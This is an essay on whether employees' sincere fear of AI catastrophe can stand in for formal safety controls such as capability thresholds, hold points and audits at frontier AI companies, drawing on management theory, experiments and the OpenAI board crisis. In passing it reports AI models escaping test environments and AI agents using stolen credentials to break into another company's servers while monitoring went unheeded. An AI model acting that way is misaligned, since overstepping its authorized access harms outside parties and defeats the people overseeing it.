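# Whether Staff Belief in AI Risk Can Substitute for Formal Safety Controls

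## The claim that worried staff make formal checks less necessary

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and an unusual number of the people who work there say the technology could end in catastrophe, including human extinction. Some observers conclude that such companies need fewer compulsory tests, sign-offs and inspections than a firm whose staff think they are making ordinary software. They reason that people who fear what they are building will take care without being made to.

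Shared belief is the sincere conviction, common among a company's staff, that its technology could cause a catastrophe. The substitution claim is that a company with strong shared belief needs fewer or weaker formal controls. This is the natural argument for mission-driven self-governance, the practice of relying on a company's purpose and its people's values, instead of outside rules, to keep it safe.

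### Three versions of the claim

The replacement version of the claim is that staff belief can replace formal controls entirely. The argument is that if staff would refuse to release a dangerous model, a rule against releasing it adds only paperwork. Anyone who accepts this must think that belief alone is enough to prevent a dangerous release, even when staff are mistaken or their managers overrule them.

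The claim that worried staff make formal checks less necessary is more modest than the claim that they can replace the checks, and probably more tempting to a board or a regulator. The checks would remain but be lighter, with a self-assessment instead of an outside audit, for example, or a longer gap between reviews. The difficulty is that someone has to measure how strongly staff believe in the risk and decide how far that belief justifies relaxing the checks.

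In the support version, belief only makes controls work better. A tester who thinks a model may be dangerous will look harder for the danger than one who is filling in a form, but all the same checks are still needed. Economists call two things substitutes when having more of one lowers the value of adding the other, and complements when it raises that value. The support version treats belief and controls as complements, so it is strictly not a substitution claim, and a company that accepted it might reasonably add controls as its staff grew more worried. Evidence that worried people test more carefully therefore supports this version but not the other two.

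### What counts as a formal control

A formal control is a written check that applies regardless of what the people involved believe. If a company replaced its entire staff overnight with competent people who thought the danger was imaginary, its formal controls would be the steps the new staff still had to complete before releasing a model. Any precautions they dropped would have been part of the company's culture.

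Capability thresholds are the best-known example at AI companies. A company specifies in advance which dangerous capabilities would require stronger safeguards, such as the ability to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and commits to adding those safeguards if tests show that a model has them. Anthropic set such thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it first issued in 2023 to manage catastrophic risk. Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework twice in 2025, according to *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's regular grading of AI companies.

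A hold point is a step that a project may not pass until someone has accepted specified evidence. For the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), companies reported whether outside safety tests came before or after they gave their own staff broad access to a new model. One company had finished the tests before, another finished them after, and a third had finished only certain kinds of test beforehand. Outside testing that finishes after broad internal use may still inform the public release, but it cannot serve as a hold point for internal deployment.

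In an independent review, people who did not build the model judge the evidence about it. An audit determines afterward whether the company followed its own rules. Protected reporting gives employees a channel for raising concerns and a guarantee against retaliation. The questionnaire for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has 16 questions on whistleblowing policies, compared with six on outside testing before release and three on internal deployment.

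Many large organizations arrange such checks using the three lines model. The teams that build and run a system manage its risks, a separate risk department oversees them, and internal audit independently checks both. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) and *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) apply this model to AI. Relying on culture instead leaves most of the work of the risk department and internal audit to the people who build the system.

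### Whether the belief is real

In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, two colleagues who remained there publicly described their fears about AI. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads the company's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and estimated the chance at above 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. His fear is about future systems, and he called the risk from existing models "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which cites the BBC.

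Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He added that senior employees generally worry more than junior ones. If he is right, this supports the claim that worried staff make formal checks less necessary, because the more worried employees also have more power over decisions. However, this is one insider's impression rather than a survey result.

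Other insiders have said similar things. Several researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported the warning, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. More than 1,300 had signed by September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic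 researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. The statement does not mention extinction, so signing it is evidence of serious worry but not of any particular probability estimate.

Critics suspect the companies of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the incumbents, Axios reported. The AI researcher David Krueger rejected the idea of a publicity stunt in testimony to Canada's parliament, which openparliament.ca reproduces. He argued that the concern goes back decades and is older than either OpenAI or Anthropic, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate it. His view seems about right, because marketing may explain how loudly a company talks about the danger but doesn't easily explain why researchers were worried before there was a product to sell.

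Another objection, made by Shendruk (2026) in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, is that no data support the 10% figure and that its precision lends authority to a guess. Axios observed that within a lab, such a figure can simply be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Staff can still act on a sincere fear even if the probability is unreliable, but the lack of measurements does weaken the substitution claim, because they cannot use such an estimate to determine when, or with which model, the risk has become too high. Capability thresholds are designed to determine this.

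### What surveys of researchers add

Surveys cover many more people than a few outspoken employees. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported the newest survey in November, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. People can favour that policy out of worry about jobs, misuse or extinction.

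*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, the 272 participants judged that 18 of 24 listed risks each had a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years if things went on as usual. Catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a far lower bar than Hubinger's. The panel assigned the highest responsibility for dealing with these risks to AI developers and to governance actors, which include governments, regulators and standards bodies. So these experts, at least, did not treat grave risk as a reason to leave safety to the developers alone.

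The older surveys give mixed evidence. AI Impacts, a research group, has polled AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. In the 2022 round, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe outcome, as Nolan recounts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the next round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. One question asked for the probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among 1,321 replies, the median was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The gap suggests that a minority gave very high estimates, and frontier companies may have hired a large share of that minority.

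Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey, objecting that many of the questions took an existential-risk perspective from the start. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the result hardly changed across four different wordings, one of which produced a median of 10%. This is a fair reply to the charge that the result came from one unusual wording, but it doesn't quite answer Dietterich's objection, which was about the subject all the wordings share.

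In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead let researchers name their own worry. They analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024, and only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. Malicious use came first at about 11%, and 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. The two results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation. But a fear that ranks below several others is a weaker motive for stopping a project than a median of 5% alone suggests.

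These surveys cover the field as a whole, and 77% of the respondents whom O'Donovan and colleagues reached work in universities or research organizations. A frontier company's staff are a selected group, which affects what their agreement proves. One commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a poll of people attending a meeting on existential risk, complained that the organizers had invited people partly for holding certain views, told them to read memos arguing for those views, and then presented the result as what leading thinkers believe. A company that recruits people for their fear of AI would produce agreement in much the same way. That agreement would be weak evidence of how dangerous AI is, but it would show that the belief is widely held in the company, which is all the substitution claim requires at this stage.

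### What the worried staff ask for

Staff who worry about AI risk mostly ask for more restraint from outside, which suggests they don't think their shared belief makes formal controls unnecessary. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, because each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own.

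A defender of the discount version could reply that the signers want rules for the whole field, chiefly to bind their rivals, and may still think their own company could manage with lighter ones. This reply is partly persuasive, but it seriously weakens the replacement version. The signers, who include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, say they cannot act on their belief by slowing down work at their own companies.

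Stated fear of AI also does not reliably lead to support for formal controls. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a public statement on extinction risk and in 2023 urged US senators to require federal licensing and external audits. But in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. At Anthropic, belief and controls have so far gone together. Its staff speak more openly of extinction than staff at any other company, and it earned the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. This fits the version of the claim in which belief supports controls, though one company's record is not enough to tell which produced the other.

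### What must hold for belief to act as a control

A belief restrains a company only through what people do with it. Five conditions have to hold.

1. Staff notice the hazard. A general fear of superintelligence does not point to a fault in a particular model. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, as Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported. Neither the fear at those companies nor their written controls prevented it.
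2. They say so. Hubinger and Marks voiced their fear in public while still employed, which suggests that senior researchers at Anthropic can talk freely about the danger in general. Objecting to next week's release, in a room with the people who have promised it to customers, is harder.
3. They can change the decision. Many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down", Marks wrote, and the developers continue anyway, for commercial reasons and because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals.
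4. They keep the belief under pressure. In September 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A conviction that staff formed at a small research outfit has to survive that, along with rapid hiring and long stretches in which nothing goes wrong.
5. Outsiders can rely on all this. Axios called the insiders' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", and the same is true of the private resolve behind them. A test report with a date and a signature at least gives an outsider something to check.

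The first four conditions must all hold, which can be doubtful even when each one is likely. For illustration, if each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Formal controls depend on people too, since someone has to run the test and interpret the result honestly. But where a hold point is in force, work stops by default until someone accepts the evidence, so a worried employee does not first have to win an argument about whether to wait.

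## How shared belief can restrain a company without rules

Someone has to write a hold point before the work reaches it, so they must predict what could go wrong and what evidence would settle the matter. Frontier AI companies discover many of their models' abilities only after training them, so their rule-writers will miss things. The best case for substituting shared belief for formal controls starts with these gaps. Defenders argue that people who fear a catastrophe will deal with dangers the rules leave out, without bonuses or supervision. They also make the bolder claim that checking up on such people makes them less careful. Organization theory, economics and social psychology offer some support for these arguments, though the main studies are not about AI.

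### Work that rules cannot specify

*Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (Ouchi, 1980) describes three ways of getting people with different aims to cooperate. In a market, prices coordinate people, and someone buying a candy bar doesn't need to know the seller's motives. In a bureaucracy, an employer sets rules and gives superiors the authority to direct and check the work. In a clan, members have absorbed the organization's aims so thoroughly that they are already inclined to do what is best for it. Clan control therefore relies on shared values and on choosing and training the right members.

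Whether a market, a bureaucracy or a clan is most efficient depends on how far people's goals diverge and how hard it is to judge what each person contributes. Markets can cope with selfish people as long as output is easy to measure. They fail in Ouchi's example of a steel mill. Its 10,000 workers could in principle contract with one another, but nobody can tell what each one adds to the finished steel, so the mill employs and supervises them instead. When tasks become so unusual or interwoven that even a supervisor has no fair standard for judging them, bureaucracy also fails, leaving only the clan. Ouchi observed that clan-like companies were typically in technologically advanced or closely integrated industries, where teamwork is common and technologies change often, a description that fits frontier AI companies well.

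His remarks about rules are the most relevant to AI safety. Each rule deals with a specific problem, so an organization needs many rules and can never cover every contingency. It writes rules for routine decisions and refers exceptions to managers. When the work is very uncertain, there are so many exceptions that managers become overloaded and decide badly. A clan's traditions are vaguer than rules, but a member who fully understands them has something like a theory of how the organization should work, and can deduce from it what to do in a new case.

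Suppose a company's policy requires it to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A tester notices that the model does badly on the dangerous questions only when they are worded like an exam, a problem the policy does not mention. A tester who merely follows the policy would record a low score and let the model pass, but one who is afraid of releasing a dangerous model would remember what the test was for, realize that the score may mean nothing, and report the problem even though no rule requires it. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic uses much the same idea to argue against rigid commitments.

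The argument seems right that values reach cases that rules miss. But the tester in the example would have had no score to doubt if the policy hadn't required the test, so the example gives no reason to drop the policy. Ouchi did not treat the clan as a complete alternative either. He wrote that real organizations may combine all three mechanisms in differing degrees, and that shared values and beliefs are relatively rare in formal organizations.

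Clan control also takes years to establish, because new members cannot work effectively until they have learned the traditions. Ouchi cited the earlier theorist Elton Mayo's view that unstable employment is the main threat to it. An AI company may need less time if its recruits already fear the technology, because they arrive with some of the right aims, though not yet with shared habits for acting on them. A clan is also very vulnerable to members who pursue their own ends, because it lacks the close auditing that would catch them.

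More seriously, Ouchi was writing about a different kind of uncertainty, namely how to tell what a particular worker had contributed. Close colleagues can often judge this from signals too subtle to record in an audit, but they may know no more than the auditor about a new AI hazard. They may know that a researcher is careful and sincere and still have no idea whether the model is safe. Ouchi also compared the three mechanisms by how efficiently they satisfy the parties to an exchange that it is fair. A mechanism can do well by that standard and still expose outsiders to a rare disaster.

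### Why people who value the mission need less incentive

Even if worried staff would recognize an unforeseen danger, they still have to make the effort to look for it. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), the economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak explained why some workers make an effort without much reward. These "motivated agents" value their employer's mission as well as their pay. Examples include doctors committed to saving lives and judges committed to justice.

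In their model, an employer hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses a level of effort, *e*, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of success. Effort costs the worker *e*²/2, so each additional bit is harder than the last. The employer cannot observe effort and can only offer a fixed wage, *w*, plus a bonus, *b*, if the project succeeds. A motivated worker also gets a personal benefit from success, which we can call *m* and measure in the same units as money. The worker's expected payoff is then

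*w* + *e*(*b* + *m*) − *e*²/2.

The marginal cost of effort is *e*, and the marginal benefit is *b* + *m*. The worker therefore raises effort until

*e* = *b* + *m*.

In this model, caring about the mission is a perfect substitute for a bonus. If success is worth *V* to the employer and *m* to the worker, and the worker has no attractive alternative job, the employer chooses the bonus *b* that maximizes (*V* − *b*)(*b* + *m*). This bonus is half the difference between *V* and *m*, or zero if the worker values success at least as much as the employer does. For example, if *V* is 0.4, the results for three workers are as follows.

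| Worth of the mission to the worker | Bonus the employer offers | Effort, and so the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The worker who cares most gets no bonus but still works two and a half times as hard as the worker who cares only about money. If success means finding a dangerous flaw before release, this is close to what defenders of the substitution claim have in mind. A manager cannot easily see how hard a tester has looked, so it helps a great deal if testers want to find the flaw.

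Some evidence suggests that real employers behave this way. Besley and Ghatak cite research showing that for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for managers than nonprofit hospitals do, as their model predicts if nonprofit managers care more about the mission. They also cite a finding that nonprofit hospitals tied top managers' pay more closely to economic performance as managed care spread and competition grew. In the model, this happens because better offers elsewhere force a mission-driven employer to pay bonuses too. The employer therefore saves less from having motivated staff when profitable rivals compete for them.

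However, belief replaces a bonus in this model. The model includes no required test, audit or power to halt the project, so we cannot use it to judge whether belief makes any of these unnecessary. Failure is also worth nothing to either side, as if the project had never happened. That is a reasonable simplification for a charity or a school, but not for a release that could kill people. In the example, even the most devoted worker misses the flaw half the time. My numbers are arbitrary, but Besley and Ghatak assume throughout that effort stays below 1, so some chance of failure always remains. A second check is therefore still useful when staff are highly motivated. Adding an equally devoted tester, whose mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, would cut the chance of missing the flaw from 50% to 25%.

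The model also depends on the worker and the employer wanting the same thing. A worker whose idea of the mission differs from the employer's values success less and puts in less effort. Besley and Ghatak worried that an employer might hire people for one mission and later drift towards another, and they saw this as an argument for a board of trustees to safeguard the mission. Their theory therefore supports a formal check on leaders, even though it also explains why motivated workers need smaller bonuses.

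### When checking people makes them try less

Nothing so far shows that formal controls do harm. A rule requiring an effort of at least 0.3, if anyone could enforce it, would not affect a worker who was already at 0.5. A company could keep such a rule in case it had misjudged someone. Anyone who wants to justify removing controls needs evidence that the controls make committed people behave worse.

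The best-known evidence is an experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They gave one participant in each pair, the agent, 120 points. The agent could transfer points to the other participant, the principal, who received two points for each one transferred. Beforehand, the principal chose whether to require a minimum transfer, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the treatment. A purely selfish agent would transfer as little as possible, so a principal facing such an agent should always impose the minimum.

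Control often backfired. When the minimum was 5, agents transferred about 12 points on average if the principal imposed it and about 25 if the principal left them free. When it was 10, the averages were about 18 and 23. When it was 20, they were about 25 and 27, which was not a significant difference. Many agents seem to have taken control as a sign of distrust and given less in response. In a further treatment, the experimenters set the minimum of 5 themselves, and agents gave much more than when a principal had chosen to impose it, so they apparently objected to the principal's choice rather than to the limit itself.

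If the same thing happened at an AI company, a researcher who had been searching hard for dangerous behaviour might do only what was required once given a compulsory checklist. That would be a reason to have fewer controls, especially for the people who had cared most beforehand.

But this result was weaker when the experiment was repeated. In *Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the treatments with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, using 476 participants. They largely confirmed that control makes some people less generous, but the effect was usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of the minimum. So there is decent evidence that control can reduce goodwill toward an employer, but much weaker evidence that the employer would do better without control.

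*Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* reports an experiment in which control had hidden costs even when the principal and the agent stood to gain financially from the same outcome. This is a version of the situation at a company with strong shared belief, where everyone supposedly has the same interests. The experiment added an investor to the game and let the principal limit how far the agent could return the investor's favours. The costs were smaller when the restriction was an impersonal rule set in advance for all agents than when a principal imposed it on one individual.

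Formal controls are impersonal by definition, so a company that requires every model to pass an outside test is not accusing any particular researcher of carelessness. Consent also seems to help. Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider found in 2012 that a minimum both sides had agreed on often did not reduce effort. An AI company that asks its safety researchers to help write its testing rules would be closer to that situation than to Falk and Kosfeld's. On this evidence, the risk that controls reduce effort is a reason to design them carefully rather than abolish them.

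The averages also hide the effect on the least generous people, which matters for safety. An imposed minimum of 5 points reduced many people's generosity, but it also forced anyone who would have given nothing to give 5. Only the total matters if the aim is to collect as many points as possible, but if one careless release could cause a catastrophe, a company should worry most about its least careful decision. It might sensibly accept slightly less enthusiasm from everyone else in exchange for a minimum standard of care. Neither Falk and Kosfeld's experiment nor the repetitions measured how often a rare and very costly failure occurred.

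### Values and sanctions at work

Real jobs last much longer than laboratory games, and employees have reputations and careers to protect. The psychologist Tom Tyler (2005), in *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, compared two ways of getting employees to follow rules. The command-and-control approach relies on detection and on rewards or punishments. The self-regulatory approach relies on employees' own ethical judgements about whether the organization's authorities and rules are legitimate and whether the rules match their moral values.

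Tyler distinguished ordinary compliance from voluntary deference, which means following the rules even when nobody would find out. A company that trusted its staff instead of checking their work would depend on voluntary deference.

He and Steven Blader tested the two approaches in a pair of surveys, also published in 2005. The first covered 540 employees of a multinational bank's US division, and the second covered 4,430 employees and 831 supervisors at organizations across the country, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence*. Employees reported how often they followed or broke rules, how likely they thought anyone was to notice, and how much the consequences mattered to them. They also rated the legitimacy of their organization's authorities and how well its values matched their own. In the second survey, supervisors also rated employees' behaviour, because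 people may describe their own conduct too favourably.

In the bank, legitimacy and shared values were more strongly related to rule-following than detection and sanctions were. The second survey's results were more mixed, according to Blader and Tyler's summary, published by NYU Stern. In employees' own reports, values again had more influence on deference and rule-breaking. But detection and sanctions had more influence than values on ordinary compliance, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Employees' belief that someone would notice their behaviour was related to all three outcomes. Blader and Tyler still concluded that the self-regulatory approach was generally more effective.

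The deference result is the most useful evidence here for the substitution claim. It suggests that people with the right values behave well in situations that supervisors cannot see. But these are correlations, and some other factor, such as contentment, may lead employees both to think well of their employer and to follow its rules. The bank's respondents had also worked there for 13 years on average, longer than either OpenAI or Anthropic has existed, so they had had time for the slow socialization that Ouchi thought a clan needs.

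Tyler and Blader measured how well people followed existing rules. Their results suggest that a company's testing policy will work better if staff believe in its purpose. This fits the claim that belief supports formal controls, but the results do not show what would happen if the company kept those staff and dropped the policy.

Their measure of legitimacy raises another problem. It counted employees as seeing authority as more legitimate if they agreed with statements such as "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified". In a bank, this attitude probably does help people follow the rules. In an AI company whose managers wanted to release a dangerous model, it would make staff less likely to refuse. Tyler deliberately set aside cases in which leaders create an unethical climate for their own profit, and assumed leaders who want their employees to follow the rules. But the claim that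 staff belief can substitute for formal controls has to cover leaders who would rather not be restrained.

The Institute for Public Relations concluded from the research that managers should reduce or eliminate the monitoring of employees. It stated that monitoring and reliance on employees' own motives cannot work at the same time, because external pressure may undermine those motives. The second survey does not support so strong a conclusion, since values and the expectation of detection were both related to better behaviour. The advice also concerns a particular kind of control. Tyler's examples of workplace surveillance include cameras, drug tests and locker searches. A company could drop all of these and still require an independent test of every new model.

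### Staff who have already quit once

In AI, the argument depends on who works at these companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and it has since hired others who quit OpenAI in protest. Anthropic's defenders argue that such people would be extremely hard to deceive. If its leaders were pursuing profit and only pretending to care about safety, they would have to hide it from colleagues who had already left one company over that kind of behaviour.

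The threat of resignations could restrain leaders even if nobody resigned. Someone who has given up a good job on principle has shown how much they value the mission, so their threat to do it again is believable. Leaders who expect to lose scarce researchers and face damaging publicity have a reason to avoid a reckless plan. A deception is also harder to hide when many people know about it. If 100 people knew and each independently had only a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87).

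I find this fairly convincing as an argument against a long-running conspiracy at the top, but less convincing as an argument that shared belief protects against recklessness in general. People who left OpenAI for Anthropic could continue the same work among people who shared their fears. Someone leaving Anthropic may not have such an attractive alternative, so we can't infer from a past resignation how readily the same person would resign again.

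Staff also have to recognize that something is wrong. Critics of Anthropic point out that its leaders can explain each controversial decision internally, using information that outsiders lack, and that employees may find every explanation reasonable. Honest leaders who had made difficult choices would probably give good explanations, but so would persuasive leaders who had gradually abandoned the mission. Employees who have seen through one company's management have some practice in telling the two apart, though the next case may not look much like the last.

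Defenders who dismiss the idea of a conspiracy can still worry about more ordinary failures. Leaders may sincerely hold biased beliefs about what serves the mission, or report events selectively without feeling that they are deceiving anyone. Less committed employees may make important decisions without enough oversight. Busy people may forget things. Suppose two teams each assume the other has run a safety test, and nobody has. Everyone involved may be terrified of AI and willing to resign over a dangerous release, but they do not know that the test was never run. A release procedure that requires the test result would stop the launch until someone noticed it was missing.

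## What staff can do when they object to a decision

When an employee notices that a safety test is missing, someone with authority over the launch still has to hear about it and act. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of what people do when an organization they belong to goes wrong. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or make any attempt to change the situation, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organization, makes people slower to leave and more willing to try voice first.

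Managers listen more carefully to staff who might leave. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and managers then hear fewer complaints. Hirschman thought the choice between leaving and staying to object was especially hard when an organization caused harm that its former members would suffer too. A researcher who expects AI to kill everyone gets no safer by resigning, and so has a good reason to stay and argue.

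The hope of preventing something worse can become an excuse for staying. Hirschman discussed American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but kept their jobs for that reason. He drew on James Thomson, a former White House aide, who described how the Johnson administration made its dissenters harmless. George Ball, a senior State Department official, became the accepted devil's advocate. His colleagues heard him out, felt that they had considered the other side, and carried on with the war. A safety researcher who asks for more time before every release could easily end up in the same role.

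### Raising a concern and refusing the work

In the break-out that OpenAI announced in July 2026, its AI agents used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Months earlier, according to a New York Times report, two employees had emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of that report.

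The two employees had noticed a specific weakness in the monitoring and described it in writing to executives with the power to fix it. The matter went no further because the employees had to persuade the executives, under a release deadline, that the monitoring was inadequate. A hold point would have required the executives to show that it was adequate before the release could proceed.

The executives may look worse in hindsight than they deserve, since they presumably receive many warnings and most are not followed by a break-in. Still, this warning seems to have been about something that mattered. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI said in late October that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI built those monitors after it knew what had happened, so the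 replay probably overstates how well they work.

Staff concerns can also lose support gradually. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a 2024 commentary, describes a pattern in which executives back a safety team, lose interest as commercial incentives take over, and gradually cut its funding. When members of the team speak out, the company dissolves it and declares that its work is now everyone's responsibility. A journalist selected the examples, which come from Meta, Google and OpenAI, so they cannot show how often this happens.

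Staff who fail to change a decision by arguing can refuse to do the work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage with AI. Bloomberg reported that a group of engineers had also refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive military contracts. Google decided not to renew the Maven contract and promised not to design AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. Refusing is most effective when few other people can do the job. *Pacing the Frontier* says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If those companies are right, AI will soon be able to do more of the work that staff might refuse, and refusing will have less effect.

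### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

The largest show of staff power at an AI company so far was against a board that had just used a formal control. In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's commercial business. Its duty was to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, and investors had no vote. The board's power to dismiss the chief executive was supposed to be the final safeguard if the company's leaders strayed from that mission.

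On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors removed the other two, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, from the board. They also dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman, who was also the company's president, then resigned. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In public they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed the board to take Altman back. The board instead hired a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would employ Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group.

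In a letter to the board published on Monday, staff threatened to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They said Microsoft had promised a place to every OpenAI employee. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who had said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced a deal under which Altman would return and only D'Angelo would stay of the four directors who had removed him.

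Many of the signers also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt.

On one reading, staff defeated a control. The directors had concluded that they couldn't trust what the chief executive told them, which is the situation their power to remove him existed for, and the staff made that power unusable within five days. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She and McCauley wrote in The Economist that year that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. The staff's threat to leave also fits this reading, because carrying it out would have moved much of OpenAI's research to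 an ordinary public company, where no board with a duty to humanity would have overseen it.

On the other reading, the board used its power to remove Altman badly, and staff corrected the mistake. The directors had accused him of dishonesty without giving examples, and the signers said they had asked for specific facts and received no written evidence. The signers also had good reason to doubt the judgement of directors who seemed to have no workable plan for the company after removing him. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to investigate, concluded in 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It found that a breakdown of trust had caused the decision, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

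The second reading is a fair criticism of the board's behavior, but it does little to support the substitution claim. Even if the staff were right about Altman, they formed their view without the evidence the directors had, and they had no way to test it. The number of signatures also doesn't show how many people sincerely agreed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, refused to sign, and at least in his telling, signing had become a test of loyalty. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi lists this refusal first when summarizing Aschenbrenner's explanation of his firing, but cautions that this is only one side of the story.

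The crisis also suggests that a formal control should be narrow. Dismissing the chief executive threatened everybody's job, so almost everybody had a reason to resist. A power to hold back one model until it passed one test would threaten far less, and staff who feared AI would have less reason to fight the control.

### The July 2026 letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, took on a much broader subject but demanded less of the companies. Its signers argued that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They wanted government help to develop the tools for a slowdown, but Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

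The statement had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July. Besides Amodei and Pachocki, the signers included the chief scientists of Anthropic and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Their aims differed slightly. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Stan reported that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. This made it safe to sign, which probably explains some of the signatures, and it means we cannot infer from the statement whether staff would oppose their employers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI. That is little more than half the number who had signed the letter supporting Altman, although the company had grown several times larger in between. The statement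 and the letter differed in too many ways for the comparison to prove much, but it gives no sign that fear of AI moves OpenAI's staff more than a threat to their company does.

By late October OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to a letter from members of Congress that Constantin described. The July statement had contained no request for such a pause, and the members discussed it in connection with the security incidents. They wanted OpenAI to continue the pause until there was independent oversight. Without that oversight, OpenAI could end the pause whenever it chose.

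### The October 2026 dismissals

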